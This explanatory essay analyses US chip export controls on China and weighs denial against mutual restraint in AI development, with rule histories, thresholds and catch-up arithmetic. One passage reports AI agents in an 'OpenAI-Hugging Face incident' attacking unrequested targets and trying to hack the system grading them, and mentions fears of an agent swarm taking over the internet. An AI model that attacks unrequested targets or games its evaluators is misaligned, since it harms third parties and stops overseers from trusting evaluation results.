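# Slowing rivals through chip controls or slowing together: the evidence on two AI strategies

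## What the two strategies are and how chip controls work

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States government has used that position to keep the strongest chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI see a safety benefit in these controls as well as a military one. They argue that if Chinese developers fall further behind, American developers can slow down and make their systems safe without losing their lead. Others want both countries to agree to slow down.

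Denial means slowing a rival's AI development by withholding inputs, chiefly chips and chipmaking tools, while one's own side continues. Mutual restraint means that two or more rivals each limit or slow their AI development on the condition that the others do the same, for example through a shared ceiling on the processing power (compute) that goes into a single model. A government can practise denial without the rival's consent, provided its allies help. Mutual restraint requires that consent, along with a way for each party to check that the others comply (verification).

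The two strategies gain time in different ways. Suppose an American company could build a dangerous new system in January and a Chinese company could match it in July, giving the American company a six-month lead. Denial might delay the Chinese system until December, extending the lead to eleven months, but the American system still arrives in January unless the company chooses to wait. Its safety margin is the part of the lead it can use for waiting without being overtaken, which depends on both the size of the lead and how well it can judge its rival's progress. Under mutual restraint, both companies build the system later, whatever the gap between them. The danger is that one side cheats and builds it first.

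### What the controls are for

Supporters of chip controls have at least three aims, and often shift between them. Some want to win, which means having the best models, and whatever power comes with them, before China does. Some want more time to make AI safe. Others want something to trade for a concession. One export rule can serve all three aims for a while, but they eventually conflict. A company that is trying to win has little reason to use its lead to be more cautious. Controls provide bargaining power only if the government is willing to lift them, and lifting them ends the denial of chips. So proof that the controls have hurt Chinese chip buyers would please someone who wants to win, but would settle very little for someone who wants time for safety.

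The government's stated reasons for chip controls are mostly about competing with rivals. The rules of December 2024 aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes American export rules, loosened one of them in January 2026 but still cited the need to maintain American technological superiority, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau also issued the rule of November 2026, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The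 grounds in that rule include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but none of the reasons cited here is to gain time for safety research.

US officials began to bargain openly over chip controls in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* separates "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking permanently, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes so that it can lift them in exchange for concessions. Rhodium found the April 2025 ban on one Nvidia chip, the H20, hard to classify. Three months after imposing it, officials claimed for the first time that they had always meant to use it as leverage in negotiations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that lifting it was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such trade.

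### How an AI chip gets made, and who holds each step

Making a chip starts with design. The leading designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American, and designers everywhere rely on specialised software that the United States has also restricted at times. The main Chinese designer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend series.

The hardest chipmaking tools to replace are the lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use. Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American companies make other essential tools. China has its own toolmakers, including Naura and AMEC, but its most advanced factories still rely on foreign machines.

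Fabrication is the printing and etching of the chip itself, and factories that do this for other companies' designs are called foundries. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading chips, and Samsung in South Korea is the other big advanced foundry outside China. Huawei depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the chip working. The leading makers are South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Memory has become more of a bottleneck. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. The paper also notes that Chinese companies already make an older generation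 of this memory and had announced plans to ship a newer one by 2026.

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does much of this for Nvidia, and specialist companies, many of them in Asia, do much of the rest. Finally, data centre operators install the packaged chips by the thousand. The United States has by far the most data centre capacity, but Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries have sites where Chinese companies rent American chips.

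The United States holds chip design and a large share of the tool technology, while the rest of the supply chain is in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. An American rule that applied only to goods leaving American ports would miss most of what matters, so much of the law behind chip controls is written to cover goods shipped from other countries.

### How a control works

Chip controls start with a list of controlled items. Each item has a code (advanced AI chips fall under 3A090) that determines which destinations require a government licence. Officials review each licence application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they almost always refuse, while under "case-by-case" review, they may approve. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

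A chip gets onto the list by its performance. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

Most of what an AI chip does is multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each one counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so for an Nvidia chip one can multiply the published speed by the bit length without doubling it.

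The H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The formula includes bit length so that the result is the same at 16 bits, where the chip does half as many operations. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for data in which half the numbers are zero, but the rules count only ordinary dense data.

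The November 2026 rule on rented compute applies above a total of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the threshold at about 760 H100s and calls that a very small cluster. Its model of frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

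The table shows the main figures on one scale. The values for the H20 and the B300 follow from the performance gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues report. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because the two chips differ only in memory.

| TPP | What it marks |
|---|---|
| about 2,370 | Nvidia H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market |
| 2,400 | a lower licence threshold, for chips that also exceed a density limit |
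| 4,800 | the main licence threshold, at any density |
| about 15,800 | Nvidia H100 and H200 |
| 21,000 | ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China since January 2026 |
| about 56,000 | Nvidia B300 |
| 12,000,000 | combined rented compute above which the November 2026 rule applies |

Density is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without a density limit, a designer could split one large controlled chip into several small uncontrolled ones and sell those. The H20 is just under the 2,400 threshold because sellers design chips to fit under the limit, as they have done with every threshold so far.

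Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send American goods without a licence. Because names are easy to change, in September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Since October 2023, sellers of AI chips have also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. The bureau can also write to a single company to require a licence for a particular product, without publishing a rule. Officials call this an "is informed" letter.

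The United States uses foreign direct product rules to control goods made abroad. A chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan can fall under American law because the factory used American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added new rules of this kind for chipmaking equipment. Since January 2025, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has also required foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise by one of a few permitted routes. There was good reason for this requirement, since Huawei had long obtained processor dies from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, according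 to Rhodium Group.

Stopping shipments of finished chips reduces the compute that a Chinese developer can add this year, but chips can be smuggled and a president can quickly allow sales again. Controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese factories can make themselves, but the effect takes years to show because machines already in place keep running. According to Rhodium, ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing equipment that SMIC used for advanced chips, and slow American rulemaking gave Chinese companies time to stockpile memory. The tool rules depend on what counts as an advanced chip, and Holland & Knight (2024) list the criteria. Logic chips count if they use a production process of 16/14 nanometres or less, or a non-planar transistor design. Flash storage counts if it has 128 layers or more, and ordinary working memory has its own limits on cell size and density.

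A government can tighten one kind of control while loosening the other. Rhodium expected the Trump administration to allow more chip sales to China while keeping controls on chipmaking tools, and pointed out that this combination suits Nvidia, which competes with Huawei for Chinese customers.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad controls, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chip manufacturing (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia slowed the connection, left the processor largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.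 The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s for the models that made it famous.

On 17 October 2023, the bureau released revised rules that replaced the connection test with a density test, so the A800 and H800 became controlled as well. The rules also introduced the headquarters test. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less raw speed but strong memory. Rhodium judges it ill-suited to training large models but ideal for inference, which means running a model after it is trained.

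In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. In January 2025, it published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which was far more ambitious than any earlier control. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured uses, and controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models (Hogan Lovells, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

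The announcement left it unclear whether some older provisions still applied, because the diffusion rule had absorbed them. In June 2026, the bureau confirmed in guidance that the headquarters test still applied everywhere because it predated the diffusion rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

On 9 April 2025, the US government sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter restricting the H20 chip. On 14 July, Nvidia said it would apply for licences again, after receiving assurances that it would get them. Rhodium interpreted the reversal as a change in approach. The Biden administration had tried to freeze Chinese access at a fixed level of performance. Under the new approach, American companies may sell better chips as Huawei's improve, so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American products.

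In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the government collecting a 25% fee. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its review policy to match. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Under the new policy, the total computing power of a product sent to China may not exceed half of the total sent to American customers, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must certify that no military user will have access to the chips, even remotely.

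The H200 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cut the gap between the best chip on sale in the United States and the best one exportable under the rules from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, the same gap they find under the original 2022 thresholds. By that measure, the change reversed three years of tightening, although the newly exportable chips need a licence and come under a volume cap, unlike chips on open sale. The easier review covered only exports from the United States to users in China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

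**November 2026.** Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of owning them. The October 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but it did not expressly cover selling such a company time on somebody else's chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule on this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence".

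Its main provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre abroad that will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. A data centre that starts renting to such companies after the chips arrive also needs a licence, and a data centre already renting to them has 90 days to get one. Computing for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products and videos, is exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work among linked sites, or by building American chips into a foreign product of which they are only a small part.

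The same document also requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the purchase. It removes some of the ways foundries and packagers could get around the presumption about advanced logic chips, and it formally rescinds the diffusion rule, which was never enforced.

The legal basis for the November rule is uncertain. The bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it this power. The House has passed the bill, but it is not law. Licences are decided case by case, so in practice the rule could be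 anything from a near-ban to a registration scheme.

### What the evidence has to answer

Getting from these rules to safer AI takes several steps, and each is a separate question of fact.

1. How much compute do the controls actually deny? The legal thresholds don't settle this, because smuggling, rented chips and Chinese production all add to the supply. The 23.6-fold and 3.54-fold gaps compare single chips, and assume that the controls work and that nobody else sells anything as good.
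2. How much lead results? ChinaTalk measure the effect of the November rule as a delay in compute and warn that the gap between models is probably narrower, since a follower can copy methods, steal a model, or train its own on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).
3. Do American developers spend the lead on safety? The export rules put duties on chip sellers, foundries and data centres. They leave a developer free to use its lead however it likes.
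4. How does China respond? It could fall behind and stay there, or it could put more money into its own chips than it would have otherwise, and end up harder to deny.
5. Does an agreement become easier or harder? Controls might give Beijing a reason to negotiate, and chips that a government can count might help with verification. They might also convince Chinese leaders that any American proposal to slow down is one more way of holding China back.

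## The arguments for denial, for restraint and for looser controls

Some supporters of chip controls want to keep a lead over China, while others want to use it to get Beijing to agree to a deal. Among critics of the controls, some think the race itself is the main danger and want both countries to step back from it, while Nvidia and its allies want to sell China more chips. These groups have different values, but they also disagree about facts, such as how much Chinese developers depend on American technology, and some of their factual claims can be tested.

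### Denial to keep a lead

The fullest case for staying ahead comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has left the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The argument for aiming at the wide lead goes roughly like this:

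1. The countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for it, and those countries should be democracies. (This is mostly a value judgement.)
2. Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data they need, and a shortage of compute is what holds them back. (This is factual. It would be wrong if developers with few chips kept up anyway.)
3. They stay close to American models by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. (This is factual. If a government closed those routes, the gap should grow.)
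4. Closing the routes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. (This is a forecast, and it can only be checked if governments do close them.)
5. In a close race, companies rush their releases and governments put off regulation, so a wide lead makes caution easier. (This is factual. One can look at what companies and officials do when they are ahead.)

Anthropic concludes that governments should tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. Chhabra (2025) had already told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to chips and tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

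The claim about caution matters most for safety, and Anthropic offers little evidence for it. It's plausible that a company with a rival close behind will skip tests. But nobody slows down in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 either, where American companies are still releasing models with sudden jumps in ability and their lead is still growing. The wide lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, though Anthropic doesn't say that any company would use it to wait.

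The best reply is that much of the pressure to rush comes from competition among American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for the same customers if every Chinese developer were two years behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that limits on the pace of AI would need coordination across the industry. If so, a lead over China may help companies be cautious, but it is not enough on its own.

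In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence and of refusing to consider contrary evidence. That is a bit harsh, since Anthropic does cite evidence, including Chinese executives who say that a shortage of compute holds them back. Those executives have a reason to say so, because they would like to buy American chips. But Ding has a point about Anthropic's reasoning. The company credits the controls when Chinese models are behind, blames loopholes when they are close, and concludes either way that the controls should be tighter. The way to test this is to close a loophole and see whether the gap between American and Chinese models changes. The November 2026 rule on rented chips may make that possible.

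Anthropic would also profit from tighter controls, which would weaken some of its cheapest competitors. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models often cost less than American ones and by some measures are just as capable. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes them as a threat to the market share of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also has investors to consider. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company filed a draft for a stock-market listing in June 2026. This financial interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

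### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, although this would cost his own company money (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of new AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

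His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step on its own. Outside evaluators would make it possible to check whether a company is keeping its promise to slow down, but their presence alone doesn't slow development.

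The essay also argues for denial. Amodei wants governments to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, and he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", NDTV reports. He believes these measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a report in China's state-run *Global Times*.

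*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's view of how far a country can combine denial with restraint. He argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed by more.

The sensible reading of this rule is that the United States should build a large lead and then use part of it to wait. Taken literally, the rule conflicts with keeping the lead as large as possible, because a country with that goal would never wait if each month of waiting took a month off its lead.

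ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By his own rule, today's lead would allow a delay of about half a year, and using all of it would leave the two countries level. If tighter controls stretched the lead to 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range, American companies could wait for a year and still be six months ahead, roughly where they are now.

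The bigger lead would come too late. Amodei expects the danger within 6 to 12 months and the bigger lead over three to five years. If he is right about both, the controls will not have had most of their effect by the time American companies have to decide whether to slow down.

There is a good argument that he overestimates how much of its lead America would lose by slowing. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow America closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, train on similar data for less money, and pick up ideas from blog posts or spies. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer advances to draw on, so a month of waiting should shorten the lead by less than a month. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*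 uses the same point to support American regulation without a treaty, which it says would slow China too, partly because the American models that Chinese companies exploit would be less capable.

Anthropic argues for denial on the grounds that Chinese developers stay close only because they get American chips and models. If that is true, they would struggle to overtake an American industry that had paused, because copying can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it. Anyone who stresses China's dependence should therefore worry less about slowing alone, which puts Anthropic in an awkward position. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down by itself, starts with a similar point, that the supposed need for a deal with China rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

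But the effect on the United States' lead depends a lot on how companies slow down, and ChinaTalk considers two ways. If the United States limited development inputs such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, it would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a big share of compute would shrink the lead less than one might expect. If companies instead kept building models but waited longer to release them, the true gap would probably stay the same or even widen, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

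Holding back releases therefore gives up less of the lead than other ways of slowing down, but it does little about the danger that worries Amodei most. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that was grading them. Models go through that kind of evaluation before release, so a rule that only delays release leaves the dangerous system running inside the company. Slowing development means limiting its inputs, which does give up some of the lead.

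So Amodei's two aims are compatible for a slowdown of some months, and perhaps for a year if the controls work as well as Anthropic hopes. A longer slowdown would probably need China's cooperation, which Amodei himself says global pacing requires. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, finds it contradictory to ask for that cooperation while trying to widen the lead. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry also objected, saying that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS. Beijing would complain about chip controls whatever their purpose, so these reactions don't prove much. But Xiang has found a real gap in the plan, which doesn't explain why anyone held back by the controls would agree to slow down.

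### Denial as the route to a deal

One argument for denial is that the losing side has the most to gain from a deal. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that China will accept limits on AI only if it is far behind and expects to stay there. McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden.

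McGuire first argues that Chinese leaders see safety talks as a way to get technology, and that they won't accept real limits while they think they can catch up. He cites the one official dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also cites China's long record of refusing substantive arms control.

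He then considers three ways to change their minds.

- Washington could loosen its controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises.
- It could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls while holding talks that cover only safety.
- It could carry on as now and wait for a disaster, an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

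McGuire thinks maximum pressure is the only responsible policy. He says it could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it, and would comply with their side of the deal because the US could use its superior models to detect cheating.

McGuire's claim that tighter controls would produce a lead of 18 months can be tested, though he gives no calculation for the figure. His prediction that a government far behind becomes more willing to negotiate is harder to check, but it can be compared with historical cases.

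His own historical example supports maximum pressure less than his argument requires. He says that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the first agreements came nine months after it. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the years before the crisis. On his account, then, the two sides reached agreement because of a shared fright, after a large American lead had failed to bring one about. That looks more like waiting for a disaster, an option he rejects, than like maximum pressure.

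The 2024 meeting is also ambiguous. The Chinese diplomats may have complained about export controls because they cared only about technology, or because the controls had convinced them that Washington was trying to hold China back. If the second explanation is right, more pressure would make the next meeting worse.

Another problem is that McGuire explains why China would welcome limits on American AI once the United States was two years ahead, but not why an American president would agree to them. With that lead, the United States would have less need for a deal. And since McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, it couldn't offer to relax them in return for Chinese concessions. China would be negotiating out of fear, with little to gain except American restraint, which it would have to trust the United States to deliver.

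McGuire expects fear of American AI to make Chinese leaders compliant, but a growing American lead could also make them reckless. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the US advantage became permanent. It might do so if it thought that American companies were close to AI that could match people at most mental work. If the lead were 24 months, Beijing might think this was its last chance to act.

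These objections don't refute his strongest point, which is that a government has little reason to agree to a freeze while it is behind if it thinks it is about to catch up. Anyone who wants an agreement without pressure needs to give another reason why China would sign.

### Restraint first

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think trying to win is a mistake. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could go wrong in three ways. The United States could lose. The race could start a war, perhaps a nuclear one, if one country feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or people could lose control of AI altogether. Developers can build advanced AI faster and more easily if they don't worry about safety, so a race favours those who worry about it least.

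The authors conclude that the United States should work on safety, both alone and with China, and avoid provoking a race that China doesn't clearly want. As evidence of China's intentions, they point out that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese leaders don't talk in public, or obviously behave, as though they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" almost entirely built the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and dominance.

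As evidence on the other side, Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, although a government can want a strong AI industry without wanting superintelligence. Companies are also racing each other. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to do his own specialised work as well as he does within a year. Liu says he carries on because other companies would build the models anyway, and that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one person's post, but it suggests that a developer can feel trapped in a race whatever his government intends, and that American talk of a permanent lead makes this worse.

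Rendall and colleagues also dispute the idea that a country in the lead has room to be careful. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead for extra safety work at the critical moment. They reply that this plan would require China to refrain from attacking while it watched the United States pull away, and then to accept American terms or lose a confrontation without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to use the lead for it, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

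This is a strong objection to racing but not quite one to chip controls, because a government could withhold chips from a rival and slow its own companies too, as Amodei proposes. Rendall and colleagues barely discuss the controls, except to cite the looser rules on Nvidia's H200 as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently. Their argument works against denial only if Beijing sees chip controls as part of a race. The Chinese complaints at the 2024 meeting suggest that it does, but they don't show that China raced any harder as a result.

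Other writers supply part of the missing step. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), on which Rendall and colleagues draw, that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The belief that the winner will dominate motivates countries to race, but it also gives the country that is behind a strong reason to stop the leader first, for example by attacking its data centres. They add that winning might also give enormous power to a would-be dictator at home. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that bids for dominance through AI invites its rivals to sabotage the project. On this view, denial becomes more dangerous as it succeeds, because a larger American lead gives China more reason to attack.

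One reply is that sabotage might not happen or might not work. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless computing. Governments may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to interfere. A harder objection for Katzke and Futerman is that the size of the prize also gives countries a reason to cheat on agreements. If the first country to build superintelligence will dominate, then cheating on a treaty is as tempting as winning a race, and the honest party could lose everything. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether each side could check that the other was complying.

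Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that many American policymakers treat the AI contest as zero-sum, won by whoever first builds AI with roughly human abilities. He traces the export controls largely to two sources, one of them "compute governance", the idea that the way to control AI is to control compute. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* likewise reports that the Biden administration's policy came partly from a belief that the first country to succeed would gain irreversible dominance. It also describes companies that benefited from Washington's fear of China, such as Scale, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. This history helps explain why Beijing might see the controls as part of a race. But Triolo's account of their origins doesn't establish whether the controls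 make anyone safer, since a policy with poor origins can still work.

The hardest question for advocates of restraint is what to do if China refuses to slow down. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei gives little evidence for his warnings about China, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues. Rendall and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that Americans could share safety research without a treaty, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research is a good idea under almost any policy, including maximum pressure, but it doesn't slow anyone down by itself, and it makes AI safer only if there is time to use the research.

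### Selling China more chips

Nvidia argues that looser controls would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, and the Trump administration's approach since 2025 is based on similar reasoning. If these developers can't buy American chips, the argument goes, they will buy Huawei's and write their software for them, and Huawei will use the money and experience to improve. Selling them Nvidia's chips would bring in revenue and keep some American influence over Chinese AI. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it would profit from the sales.

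The argument depends on the claim that buying American chips makes China less likely to build its own. So far the evidence looks weak. When the Trump administration offered to sell China the H200, Beijing avoided buying it to develop its own industry, according to NDTV. Anthropic add that China launched its big programmes to support chipmaking years before the export controls. They also cite an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who badly wants American chips and dismisses the worry that importing them would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling chips gives China more compute now without doing much to hold Huawei back later. But he too wants the sales to go ahead, so he may be wrong.

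Dependence on American chips gives the United States influence only if it might cut off the supply, but customers who expect a cut-off will look for another supplier. Chinese buyers have had good reason to expect a cut-off since the H20 ban of 2025.

The better argument for looser controls is about timing. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have argued that the right policy depends on whether superintelligence is near. If it is three years away, the chips that China lacks now could matter enormously, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in ten years would come too late to affect the outcome. If it is thirty years away, today's controls would delay Chinese developers during a period that matters little, while giving Huawei a protected market and decades to catch up. Someone who expects slow progress could therefore oppose tight controls even if they agree with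 Anthropic about everything else.

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, put the chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at only 50%, though forecast timelines have become much shorter since. Governments have to choose a policy without knowing which forecast is right, and a mistake in either direction is hard to undo. The United States can't take back chips it has sold, and if its controls lead Chinese engineers to learn to build their own, loosening the controls later won't remove that knowledge.

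A common reply is that if the date of superintelligence is uncertain, governments should prepare for an early one, because the stakes are higher. That is a fair reason to be wary of selling the best chips, but it doesn't settle the argument between denial and restraint. If superintelligence is three years away, a lead is more valuable, but racing to build it is also more dangerous.

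## Mathematical models and simulated races

Suppose an American company leads a Chinese rival by L months of the American company's normal progress, and the rival advances at r times that pace. If the American company stops, the rival catches up after L/r months. The table assumes an eight-month lead for illustration, since estimates of the real gap vary.

| Situation | Sum | Months until someone catches up |
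|---|---|---|
| The rival advances at full pace | 8 / 1 | 8 |
| Chip controls halve the rival's pace | 8 / 0.5 | 16 |
| The rival then spends more on AI and recovers to 0.7 | 8 / 0.7 | about 11 |
| An American competitor two months behind carries on at full pace | 2 / 1 | 2 |

The controls double the time available, but the rival's extra effort then undoes more than half of the gain. In the last row, competition among American companies leaves the leader only two months, whatever happens to Chinese chips, unless a law, an industry agreement or a merger holds back its domestic competitors.

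A company could also slow down without stopping. If it runs at a fraction s of its normal pace, a rival running at a fraction r closes a lead of L months in L/(r − s) months, or never if r is no greater than s. With the rival at full pace and the leader at half pace, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months. The leader makes eight months' progress in that time, so it has still delayed the dangerous system by only eight months. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. The rule is too strict if controls hold the rival below full pace. If they held it to half pace, the leader could also run at half pace indefinitely and keep its whole lead.

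Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay that proposes a much longer slowdown, with superintelligence developed over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, or at about a tenth of the normal pace. An American company with an eight-month lead that tried this alone would need controls to hold its rivals below about a sixth of normal pace for all ten years. Chip controls are very unlikely to do that, and the essay recommends a "verified slowdown" with China.

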